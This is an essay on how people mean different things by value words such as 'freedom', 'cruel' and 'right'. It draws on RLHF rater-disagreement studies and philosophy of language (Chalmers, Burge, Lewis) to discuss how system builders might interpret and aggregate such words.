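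Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The result then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats by a majority. The answer beats both explanations, so the meaning held by sixty raters determines the result and the other forty have no influence. In RLHF, the raters together determine what "helpful" means, but how much each rater's meaning counts depends on how many raters share it, which responses are included and how the developer processes the data.

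Pooled comparisons do well in the running example. If the four people compare every pair of outcomes and a tie counts as half a win, w4 wins 67% of its comparisons, w2 wins 58%, and w1 and w3 win 38% each. The pooled score favours w4, which would not have been chosen under any reading of "protect freedom". Each person can apply their own sense of "freedom" when comparing outcomes, and the Borda count favours outcomes that most people find acceptable.

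But comparisons don't show how much people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose w4 were worth 3 to each person instead of 7. Everyone would make the same choices, so w4 would still come first, even though its total would fall to 12, the lowest of the four. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many there are. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that matters greatly to a few.

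Those students mean the same thing by "helpful" but differ in their circumstances. The theorem covers both kinds of difference because it doesn't depend on why the raters disagree. For the same reason, a developer can't tell from the pooled score whether the raters had different meanings, needs or values.

A developer can at least detect that raters used different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the unsafe response for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and under 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each response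 a range of scores instead of one. When they trained it on both halves, differences between responses explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. A developer could infer from the low figure that the raters had used more than one standard, even though the model hadn't been told this, but couldn't infer what the standards were.

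### Words that nobody defined

Some developers have left words undefined on purpose. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an Anthropic team that collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts". Another team declined to define "harmful" because the concept is complex and subjective.

Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" is what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an "empty signifier", a word with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. Such a word is useful for rallying people who want different things. Laclau thought it also served power, because whichever group gets to define the word can present its own aims as everyone's. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, since the phrase commits nobody to anything in particular. But when a team collects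 data, it must decide which behaviour to reward and whose interpretation to use.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle the meaning of a word such as "safety". A team can fix the meaning itself by writing detailed guidelines and treating departures from them as errors, as Google did when it defined safety for its LaMDA chatbot according to its own principles. Or the team can leave the word open to learn how people differ. Both are defensible, but a team that leaves the word open and then fits one reward to all the answers loses the differences it set out to learn about. Kirk and colleagues recommend that teams say in advance which approach they are taking. They point to an early paper on training models to summarise text that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, calls disagreement about them "noise".

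Most value words must have some shared meaning, because Brazilian and British students matched most examples to the right value. Calling these words "empty" is therefore too strong, though the description fits "alignment" better than "harmful". People agree about many cases of harm. Problems arise when they disagree, which is also when a developer most needs their judgment.

Researchers have been no more careful with the word "values" itself. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant. The sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so it was bound to contain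 many papers about preferences. The reviewers also found it hard to agree on what counts as a definition. Pairs of them gave the same answer about 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. The 79% figure is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be far off for most of the papers to have explained what they meant by "values".

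### How raters differ when the words are defined

Raters can disagree even when they are given definitions of what they are rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at AAAI-26. The participants received definitions of all five qualities they rated, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, but people who rated the same response still gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

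That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the demographic groups compared. So people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation still disagreed a good deal, and a separate definition of "toxic" for each group wouldn't remove most of the variation. The groups also differed from one another. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Nobody rated the responses without definitions, so we can't tell from this study how much the definitions helped.

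Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale. How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made more difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's rating for each response. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. Averaging also leaves just one rating per response, so the majority method's smaller reduction doesn't seem to come simply from having less data, and minority ratings apparently contain information that a majority vote discards.

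The researchers measured the trained models' toxicity with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Although they had shown that people apply "toxic" differently, they judged success by a single way of applying it. Someone who thought the original responses were harmless might not see the reduction as an improvement.

In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a prompt can have more than one acceptable response. Their example is a question about when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if "Malaysia" covers the earlier Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it means the larger country formed that year with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They call it "preference-validity compression" when a method keeps one acceptable answer as its target and drops the others. Three of the 20 Malaysian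 participants judged each of 107 prompts, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges, so a method that keeps a single winner would discard a response with majority support.

The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses and is no evidence that they understood the prompts in different ways. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each participant had accepted each response with a probability of 65%, regardless of its content, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence, because some appeal to local customs or practical concerns that others didn't mention. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which would score every response.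 An acceptable runner-up can therefore keep a high score, although a model trained heavily towards the top score would still rarely produce it.

Their method of collecting answers is still useful. It lets people accept both 1957 and 1963 and give a reason for each, so they can say that both are right, depending on what the question means. They couldn't say this if they had to choose one.

### The case for leaving a word vague

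Vague words also have defenders. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that divided societies rely on what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle a question without agreeing on the reasons. People can support a law that protects an endangered species because they care about the animals, want to preserve the ecosystem or believe that God made the species. They can also agree on an abstract principle such as freedom of speech and work out how to apply it later. According to Sunstein, such agreements let people make decisions together without resolving their deepest disagreements or giving up their basic convictions, and leave room for views to change.

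Three people can all support "Protect freedom" even if no precise version of it would have won all three over. If the alternative is no agreement at all, a vague agreement may be worth having.

Andrew Critch, who interviewed people about consciousness, is more wary. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, he uses "conflationary alliance" for a group that forms around a word because its members mean different things by it. In *Conflationary Alliances*, he gives the example of people who have different notions of justice but fight for it together because they agree that something called justice is very good. Clarifying the word would divide them into factions, so he expects lasting alliances to resist clarification, whether by design or out of habit. He illustrates this with an invented conversation in which Bob tells Alice not to eat pigs, because they are conscious, and Alice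 replies that there is no scientific consensus on what consciousness is and keeps eating her pork chop.

Critch doesn't think such alliances are always wrong. He says he tries to build them only where he would be willing to acknowledge openly that people may mean different things by the word. He also thinks John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different philosophies support the same political principles, tends to produce these alliances, though it doesn't have to.

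He gives little evidence that conflationary alliances resist clarification. He calls it a tautology that a lasting one must. An alliance built on confusion can't outlast the confusion, but its members might find another reason to stay together once they understood one another. One reader who liked the idea commented that the essay would not have persuaded them if the idea hadn't already seemed intuitive.

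Ana, Ben and Chen would have such a reason. If they leave "freedom" vague and each reading is equally likely to prevail, each of them can expect (10 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4.67. If they explain what they mean and settle on w4, each gets 7. They would resist explaining only if each was confident that their own reading would win, and so expected 10. That confidence may be common, since people in the experiments on word meanings tended to overestimate how many others agreed with them. This suggests that alliances often stay vague because the members don't know that they differ, and telling them might be enough to get them to clarify.

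### Acting on a vague word in new cases

A legislature can leave a word vague because courts will interpret it later. Courts do this one case at a time and give their reasons in public, and people who dislike the result can appeal or change the law. An AI system trained on "protect freedom" has to apply the phrase as soon as someone asks it for something, perhaps in millions of conversations, before the people who agreed to the phrase have had time to argue about what it means. If nobody has said what they mean by it, the system will apply the designer's interpretation or its own, usually without a published reason or a way to appeal.

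Sunstein's argument works better when people agree on an outcome than when they agree only on a phrase. Ben and Dan both want w2, and an AI can bring it about without knowing their reasons. Their reasons matter only when a new option comes up. For example, Dan might welcome a curfew that makes the streets safer but leaves people with less to do, while Ben might object to it. (Economists worry about a related problem, "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a choice only because their differences in belief and value cancel out.) Ana, Ben and Chen agree on a phrase but want different outcomes, so the AI can't use their agreement as a guide even in the cases they have already thought about.

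Critch's worry also changes when an AI has to act. The leaders of a human alliance can stay vague for years if they avoid decisions that would expose the differences. An AI that pursues w1 exposes them at once, because Ben and Chen will see that it isn't protecting what they call freedom. Its designers can therefore either ask people what they mean before it acts or learn it from their complaints afterward. Asking first may reduce support for the principle, but that support would have been lost at the first hard case anyway.

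A developer could keep the shared word and record the different senses behind it. If the same action is best under every sense, the AI can take it without further questions. If the senses conflict, the AI can choose the option whose lowest score across them is highest. In the running example, w1, w2 and w3 each score 2 on at least one sense of "freedom", while w4 never scores below 7. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar when they judged each response by the bottom of its range of scores instead of the average. The better of their two versions reduced the share of jailbreak prompts for which the model scored the unsafe response higher from 25% with the standard reward model to 13%. It also lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points.

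To do this with value words, the developer would first have to learn which senses people hold, for example with values cards, which record what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Being cautious also works only if there is an option like w4. If the AI could choose only from w1, w2 and w3, every option would score 2 on somebody's sense of "freedom", and the AI would still need a rule for deciding whose sense to override.

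## Telling a difference of meaning from a difference of belief or value

Whoever builds the target has to know why two people give opposite answers to a question that uses a value word. A difference of belief calls for better information, a difference of value calls for a compromise, and a difference of meaning calls for translating each answer into what its speaker meant.

Choosing the wrong remedy can lead to a worse outcome. Ben says that freedom matters, while Dan says that order matters and freedom doesn't. A builder who took this for a conflict of values might compromise on w4, which is worth 7 to each of them, although w2 is worth 10 to each. The opposite mistake would be to treat a real conflict as a difference of meaning. Yudkowsky's Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world. If a builder translated his "fair" as "good for Dennis", his claim would be true, and the record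 would no longer show that he disagrees with everyone else about who should own what.

### Barring the word

The psychologist and philosopher William James described friends arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel clung to a tree trunk while the man walked round the tree, and it kept moving so that the trunk was always between them. James answered that the man did go round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

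Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, turns this remedy into a general test. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word in the sentence means. Because people often can't define the words they use, the test doesn't rely on definitions. Instead, the parties stop using the word and its synonyms, and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement either way would also settle the original one. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word; otherwise, it was verbal.

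People who argue about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still argue about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to argue about.

If the parties offer rival definitions, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with two new ones. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. They can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2 and ask what they still disagree about. They may disagree about which one moral responsibility requires. Or they may agree that freedom-2 would be more valuable and that freedom-1 is still worth something, in which case they were only arguing about a word.

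Yudkowsky recommends much the same remedy in *Disputing Definitions* (2008), where Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. They eventually agree that it makes an "alberzle", a vibration in the air, but not a "bargulum", which requires someone to hear it. Yudkowsky claims that using separate words in this way ends a substantial fraction of disputes about categories, though not all. Mácha (2017), in *Competing Ontologies and Verbal Disputes*, proposes resolving verbal disputes with the kind of ontologies computer scientists use to represent knowledge, which might let software help.

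### Ana, Ben and Dan without their words

Ana and Ben disagree about whether a man is free to travel if nobody stops him but he can't afford the fare. When they describe his situation without the word "free", they agree that nobody would stop him and that he can't go. They have nothing left to dispute about the man, so they were disagreeing only about what "free" means.

The test also works on agreements. Ana and Ben both say that the AI should do whatever is best for freedom. When they can't use the word "freedom", Ana asks for the outcome with the least interference (w1) and Ben asks for the one with the most real options (w2). Chalmers points out that agreements, like disagreements, can be merely verbal, and Ana and Ben's agreement is an example. The builder has to translate "freedom" for each of them and then still find a compromise, because they want different outcomes.

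For Ben and Dan, we have to bar both "freedom" and "order". Ben might then say that he wants people to have options they can actually take, and Dan that he wants people to be able to make plans they can count on. They rank all four outcomes the same way, but if they disagree about a new option, such as a curfew, they differ in their values. One such case is enough to show that a dispute is substantive. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the dispute is only about words, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the builder has tried.

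The test doesn't separate beliefs from values either. Two people who argue about whether a law made their country freer may still disagree after they stop using the word "freer". They may disagree about how many people the police stopped last year, or they may agree on the number and disagree about whether safer streets justified the stops. Chalmers counts both disputes as substantive, but only the first calls for information. To tell them apart, a builder has to supply the missing facts and see whether the two people still disagree, or predict whether they would.

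### Words with no plainer substitute

Chalmers allows one kind of exception. Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by the principles behind them, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. If we bar "right", they will argue about whether people ought to do it. If we bar "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree on everything else about the act, including whom it helps and which promises it breaks, and have no sentence left to disagree about. Under the test, their dispute would then count as verbal. Chalmers thinks this would be a mistake, because they still disagree but lack the words to express it. He calls such a dispute "bedrock".

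"Conscious" may be another bedrock word. Two people can agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. If the concept is bedrock, that supports the critic of Andrew Critch's interviews, because people who weren't allowed to say "experience" could only describe something else.

Bedrock words also pose a problem for the principle of charity, which says to interpret people so that what they say makes sense. Suppose two communities are thoughtful and well informed, but one says that only humans are conscious and the other says that flies are. A charitable interpreter will conclude that they use the word "conscious" differently. Chalmers replies that they may share one bedrock concept, and that one community may be wrong. Anyone trying to work out people's meanings from their behaviour,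 as philosophers do in "radical interpretation", will have to deal with such cases.

Philosophers don't agree on which words are bedrock. Chalmers's candidates include some moral sense of "ought" and the sense of "conscious" that applies to experience, but he insists that people can rarely claim a word is bedrock. The claim isn't plausible for "car", since two people who agree on everything else about an object can't deeply disagree about whether it is a car. Daniel Dennett thinks that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no further question about its consciousness remains. Some moral subjectivists likewise think that if two people agree on all the other facts, a moral dispute between them is verbal.

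The test helps a builder most with words like "cruelty" and with most uses of "freedom", because plainer words can largely replace them. It helps least with "right", "good" and "ought", because people need them to say what should be done about cruelty and freedom. To interpret those words, the builder needs some view of what determines a word's meaning when a particular person uses it. Philosophers have defended at least four such views.

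### The speaker's own dispositions

Sommers (2022), in *The Meanings of Meaning*, describes an uncle who said he had kept marmots as a child. They were hairy, they whistled, and he had bought them at a pet shop. They were obviously guinea pigs, but when corrected, the uncle insisted that the long-haired ones are called marmots. Sommers had no trouble understanding him. If the uncle asked an AI for another marmot, it should bring him a guinea pig.

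This is the best argument for individualism, the view that a person's own dispositions fix what their words mean. We can work out from those dispositions which animal will please the uncle. The philosopher Frank Jackson applies a similar idea to moral words. He thinks we learn what people mean by a word from how they would classify possible cases. On his view, a moral word gets its content from its place in a network of commonplaces, such as that wrong acts usually deserve blame. It refers to whatever best fits that place once people have thought the network through. Jackson hopes people's networks would converge. If they didn't, "right" could refer to different properties when different people use it.

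Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) adds detail to Arbital's account of "right". He thinks "right" stands for an enormous computation that no one could write down. It takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the moral arguments that would persuade the speaker, even those the speaker has never heard. People can be wrong about what is right because nobody knows all of their own computation. The computation is also fixed. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because "right" as he uses it now doesn't refer to whatever he may later want.

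The main objection is that this view makes it hard for people to disagree. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, and each refers to their own computation, both could be right. Yudkowsky answers that they are arguing from guesses about what each would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He hopes that those beliefs would be much closer together than their current ones, but grants that they might not be. In his view, only a very different mind, such as a machine that wants nothing except paperclips, would have nothing to argue about with us.

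If those beliefs would converge, Bob and Sally are discussing the same thing. But then whether they disagree today depends on where their thinking would end after a million years, which neither of them can check. The builder would also have to extrapolate both of them before knowing whether to translate Bob's "wrong" and Sally's "wrong" differently, even though those words are part of the evidence for the extrapolation.

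A comment in a LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, suggests that whether different standards amount to a disagreement may depend on the word. Bob, a family man, and Sally, a serious athlete, have different standards for what is "important", but they can still agree that he should go to his sister's concert tonight and that she should train. If they had different standards for "justice", however, they would disagree. The builder can therefore ask Sally whether she accepts that Bob should follow his standard and she should follow hers. If she does, their standards can differ without a conflict.

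Luke Muehlhauser took individualism in a more practical direction in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011). People use moral words in many ways, he argues, so the sensible response to a moral question is to ask what the speaker means by "ought" and then answer the question in that sense. In one imagined exchange, the theologian Bill Craig explains that "ought" means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". The questioner replies that no gods exist, so the definition doesn't connect to anything in reality. (What a builder should do with a word that turns out to refer to nothing, or to several things, is a problem for translation.)

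Most people couldn't answer as readily as Craig does. They argue about what they ought to do, and change their minds, without having any definition. Muehlhauser called his question-and-answer method "austere" and planned a second, "empathic" kind of metaethics, which would help people discover what they meant when they couldn't say. He never wrote those posts. *No-Nonsense Metaethics* offers a summary of his initial thoughts instead. A builder would most need the unwritten part, because the individualist rule is to interpret each person's words by how that person would apply them, and definitions are a poor guide to that.

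### The community and its experts

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge used an ordinary medical word, "arthritis", to argue against individualism, the view that what a person believes depends only on what is inside him. Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis in his joints for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. There the man's sentence would have been true. Everything inside him is the same in both cases, so Burge concludes that what he believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

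Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about experts. Most people can't tell real gold from a good imitation, but they can still talk about gold because they rely on the people who can. On this social view, an odd usage may be an error, and the best evidence for this is how people respond to correction. The patient accepts that he was wrong about his thigh, rather than replying that he was using "arthritis" in his own sense.

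Sommers's uncle did reply in that way, and Sommers uses him as an objection. If "marmot" meant marmot when his uncle said it, it is hard to explain how anyone learned about his guinea pigs from what he said. It is also unclear who the experts on value words are, since nobody has the authority over "cruel" or "free" that a chemist who can test gold has over "gold". Common usage is a poor substitute for experts, because in a society where people didn't apply "cruel" to the treatment of slaves, the first person to call slavery cruel would have been misusing the word. A defender of the social view can answer that a community's meaning includes its willingness to listen to arguments, so the reformer was right about the word and everyone else was wrong. But then usage at the time no longer settles what the word meant. There may also be no single usage to appeal to, since Martí and colleagues found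 several concepts even of a finch.

On the social view, a builder should interpret a value word by its public meaning and inform people whose usage departs from it. Their reaction is useful evidence, because someone who then withdraws the claim, as the patient did, was relying on the community for the word's meaning all along.

Chalmers offers a way to avoid part of this quarrel. Suppose the people arguing about the squirrel both use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. Then they mean the same thing, and one of them is mistaken. Chalmers still calls their dispute verbal in a broad sense, because it comes from a false belief about a word and would end if they learned how others use it. So a builder can recognise that two people have no conflict of values without first deciding whether one of them gives a word an unusual meaning or has misunderstood its usual one.

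### One meaning across different standards

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a third view in the early 1990s, in reply to Richard Boyd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Boyd holds that we all refer to a single objective property when we call things morally good. On his theory, a word refers to whatever has guided our use of it over time in a way that tends to make our beliefs about that thing more accurate.

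Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, much like our planet, where people also use "good" and "right" to decide what to do and to judge one another. The property that guides how people use these words is one that a consequentialist theory describes on Earth, but one that a theory of duties describes on Twin Earth. Boyd's theory then implies that the two populations mean different things by these words. On his theory, if we said it was right to break a promise in order to help five strangers, and they said it was wrong, we would not be contradicting each other.

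Most people hear a disagreement instead. In Putnam's older Twin Earth thought experiment, the inhabitants use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Once travellers from Earth learned this, they would stop arguing about whether water is H2O, whereas travellers to Moral Twin Earth would keep arguing about the promise. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words keep the same meaning even when people apply different standards, and many philosophers explain this by the role the words play in deciding what to do. Chalmers similarly holds that people can share the concept expressed by a bedrock word even if they make very different judgments with it.

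According to Hambly and Yeo, Janice Dowell concludes that our intuitions about whether we disagree with an imaginary community that speaks another language have no value as evidence for a theory of meaning. Being competent judges of our own words doesn't make us good judges of theirs. Supporters of the shared-role view disagree about what a moral disagreement is. Some take it to be a pair of beliefs that can't both be true. Others, according to the encyclopedia, think that moral convictions are attitudes such as desires, and that people disagree when these attitudes clash.

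The difference matters less to someone building a system to combine values than to a philosopher, because an aggregation rule works on conflicting preferences, and Ana and Ben have those whether or not their beliefs contradict each other. Under the shared-role rule, the builder leaves "ought" and "good" untranslated and treats different standards for them as different values, which call for compromise. The rule applies less clearly to a word like "freedom", which has more descriptive content. Someone who called a row of prison cells "freedom" would be misusing the word, even if they approved of the cells.

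### Arguing over what a word should mean

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggested in 2013 that people often use a word to promote a way of using it. Two people may mean different things by "torture", agree on everything that happened in an interrogation room, and still argue about whether it was torture. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute over how to use a word "metalinguistic negotiation".

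This view explains why some verbal disputes continue after everyone understands what the others mean. Chalmers thinks most verbal disputes are pointless, but he makes an exception for those over words with consequences. Whether a community counts an act as torture or terrorism affects how it treats the people who did it, and a court has to decide what counts as murder. He borrows the phrase "the ethics of terminology" from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for questions about what our words ought to mean. He thinks astronomers who disagreed about Pluto were debating whether a definition of "planet" that included Pluto would serve science and culture better than one that excluded it.

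Few speakers would describe themselves this way. Someone who says that waterboarding is torture usually believes they are talking about waterboarding, and may be offended to hear that they were making a proposal about English. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often misdescribe what they are doing when they talk. A drawback of this reply is that it lets an interpreter override what speakers sincerely say about their own words. A builder who accepts the negotiation view should ask people what purpose they want a word to serve, for example which punishments should follow when it applies, and put the competing proposals to the whole group.

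### A man who thinks only physical pain is cruel

Suppose the parents at a school vote on principles for an AI that advises teachers on discipline. Emil votes for "Never be cruel to a child". He also says, sincerely, that "cruelty" covers only physical pain, so a teacher who gets the class to laugh at a child isn't being cruel. The other parents use the word for ridicule as well as physical pain. The four views differ on what Emil has said, and so on what his vote supports.

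| View | Emil's claim that mockery isn't cruel | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's dispositions | True in his sense, unless arguments would change how he applies the word | Counts his vote against caning only, and asks about mockery separately |
| Community and experts | False, because others use "cruel" for mental suffering too | Tells him about the usual meaning and checks whether he accepts it |
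| Shared role | A judgment that mockery doesn't deserve this kind of condemnation | Treats it as a difference in values and looks for a compromise |
| Negotiation | A proposal to reserve the word for physical pain | Asks what he wants the word to do, and puts his proposal to the other parents |

Chalmers's test makes much of this disagreement harmless. If someone asks Emil about mockery without using "cruel", he may say he hates it as much as caning but calls it "humiliation". His values then match the other parents', and the AI should avoid both punishments on any of the four views. He may instead say children forget it by supper, which is a belief the school could check. Or he may grant that mockery can hurt for years and still approve of it, in which case the parents' values conflict, whatever "cruel" means.

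But Emil could also answer that he is against whatever is cruel, and that if mockery is cruel, he is against that too. Then what he wants depends on what "cruel" applies to, so the builder has to choose a view. An individualist would work out what Emil would conclude after hearing the arguments. A supporter of the social view would go by the other parents' usage, and a supporter of the shared-role view would ask whether mockery deserves the condemnation. These approaches could lead to different advice for the teacher.

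### Whether a theory of meaning can settle ethical questions

Boyd's theory of meaning, if correct, seems to give a builder a way to answer Emil's question without any ethical argument. Suppose researchers found that our use of "right" has tracked some property d, such as satisfying people's desires as far as possible. By Boyd's theory, "x is right" attributes d to x, so the sentence is true exactly when x has d. It follows that an act is right exactly when it has d, and an AI could look for acts that do.

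Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, argue that nobody should come to believe an ethical conclusion on these grounds. They claim that the argument fails to pass the justification for its premises on to its conclusion, not that its premises are false or its steps invalid. One reason is that people who use moral words are firmly disposed to check whether a property matters morally before they accept that it makes acts right. They check by thinking about particular cases, considering the property directly, or trying to bring their judgments at different levels into line with one another. A theory of what moral words mean should respect this disposition, since it is part of how people use those words, but the argument from Boyd's theory skips the check.

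Another reason is that the argument relies on what it is supposed to establish. Hambly and Yeo compare it to a visit to a zoo. You see animals that look like zebras, conclude that they are zebras, and infer that they aren't cleverly painted mules. The inference is valid, but it gives you no new reason to rule out painted mules, because you had to assume there were none before you could trust your eyes. Similarly, we accept a theory of meaning partly because it agrees with our ethical judgments, such as that giving to charity is right. If a builder chose a theory because it gave the right answer about slavery, the theory could hardly count as independent evidence that slavery is wrong.

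In an earlier paper, *Unifying Moral Methodology*, Tristram McPherson is more hopeful than Hambly and Yeo about what ethics can learn from metaethics, the study of what moral thought and talk are about. McPherson argues that plausible metaethical accounts can help to resolve disputes about method in ethics, and that metaethical research is at least roughly as well supported as research on what we ought to do. The two positions are closer than they look, because Hambly and Yeo object only to inferring which acts are right directly from what a word refers to. A theory of meaning could still affect how much we trust our intuitions without telling us which acts are right.

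Their first reason matters in practice even if the second is wrong. An AI might identify the property that has guided people's use of "cruel" or "right" more accurately than any philosopher. Before acting on that property, it should show people which acts have it and let them judge whether those acts are cruel or right, because that is how they would check a claim from anyone else.

McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, raise a different difficulty. They distinguish metaethics, which tries to explain the moral words and concepts people actually use, from the "conceptual ethics of ethics", which asks which ones people should use. They take as their model the debate about error theory, the view that moral talk attributes features that nothing has, much as an atheist thinks religious talk describes a God who doesn't exist. People who accept error theory still have to decide whether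 to abandon moral language, keep it with its faults, or reform or replace it.

McPherson and Plunkett think that other views of moral language raise the same question. A common argument against subjectivism, the view that moral claims depend on the speaker's attitudes, is that it can't make sense of disagreement. This argument may fail for the words we already have, because Bob and Sally may in fact be talking past each other when they argue about abortion. But it could still give them a good reason to adopt a word that lets them disagree. So even a perfect record of what everyone means by "cruel" wouldn't settle whether a builder's AI should use the word in any of those senses.

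Someone then has to judge which words are better. McPherson and Plunkett see strong reasons to base that judgment on norms with real authority, though they acknowledge that some error theorists deny such norms exist. To choose a sense of "cruel" for the AI, the parents at Emil's school would draw on their values, which they would probably state with words like "harm" and "respect". Each parent may mean something different by those words too. They could instead vote on descriptions of particular punishments, but they can't describe every case in advance, so the AI would still have to work out what each of them means.

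## Inferring a person's meanings from behaviour and brain

If Emil says nothing while a teacher gets the class to laugh at a child, an AI can't tell from his silence alone what he means by "cruel". What people say and do depends on their meanings, beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter seems to need to know two of these before working out the third.

Philosophers call the task of working out all three from scratch "radical interpretation". Donald Davidson took it up in a 1973 paper of that name. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he had already argued that a theory of when sentences are true can explain how their meanings depend on the meanings of their words. He now asked how anyone could arrive at such a theory for a stranger's language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that the interpreter can't start with detailed knowledge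 of the speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out meanings and beliefs at the same time.

### Two readings of one sentence

Suppose a town abolishes bus fares and pays for the buses with a new tax. Faye votes to keep the scheme and says it has made people freer. An interpreter could explain her vote and remark in at least two ways.

| | Non-interference reading | Options reading |
|---|---|---|
| By "freer", Faye means | Less subject to interference | Able to do more things |
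| She believes | The scheme has reduced interference | The scheme lets people reach more places |
| She wants | Less interference | More options |

Both readings fit what Faye did, because the interpreter has adjusted the belief and the desire to suit the meaning. But the choice between them matters for an AI that acts for her, which might cut taxes on one reading and add bus routes on the other. More observation may help. If she opposes a tax that would pay for free evening classes, the non-interference reading looks better. But an interpreter who likes the options reading can keep it by supposing that Faye thinks nobody would attend the classes.

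### Lewis's constraints

An interpreter therefore needs some limits on these adjustments, and Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, proposed six. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that has ever reached his senses, and have to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts settle the mental ones, and by what rules; he wasn't offering a practical method. He took the rules from common sense about people.

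The principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what we think he ought to. Lewis makes allowances for Karl's circumstances, because a crude version of the principle would give Karl our own opinions. In Lewis's version, the same method of learning from evidence must yield approximately our beliefs given our evidence and Karl's beliefs given his. Likewise, the same basic values must yield approximately our desires given our beliefs and Karl's desires given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing also shapes people. For example, it can affect whether Karl likes raw eel.

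Rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The action he takes should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. Truthfulness requires that Karl want to utter a sentence only when it is true under the meaning we assign to it, expect the same of his neighbours, and believe them when they speak.

Of the remaining principles, Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules to produce the meanings of all Karl's sentences. Under Manifestation, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The Triangle principle requires each belief or desire to be the same whether we express it in his language or in ours.

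If Faye has read her tax bill and knows of nothing in the bus scheme that reduces interference, the principle of charity favours the options reading, because the other reading gives her a belief that her own evidence contradicts. The case would be less clear if inspectors had searched passengers for tickets before the scheme. She could then reasonably think that the scheme had reduced interference, and the interpreter would have to look at how she uses "freer" elsewhere.

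Davidson starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to start from all of Karl's behaviour, with speech as one kind, and to work out his beliefs and desires before assigning any meanings. This order suits a builder who distrusts value words, because the builder can work out what Faye wants before deciding what she means by "freer". Lewis's approach also requires far more evidence than a survey provides.

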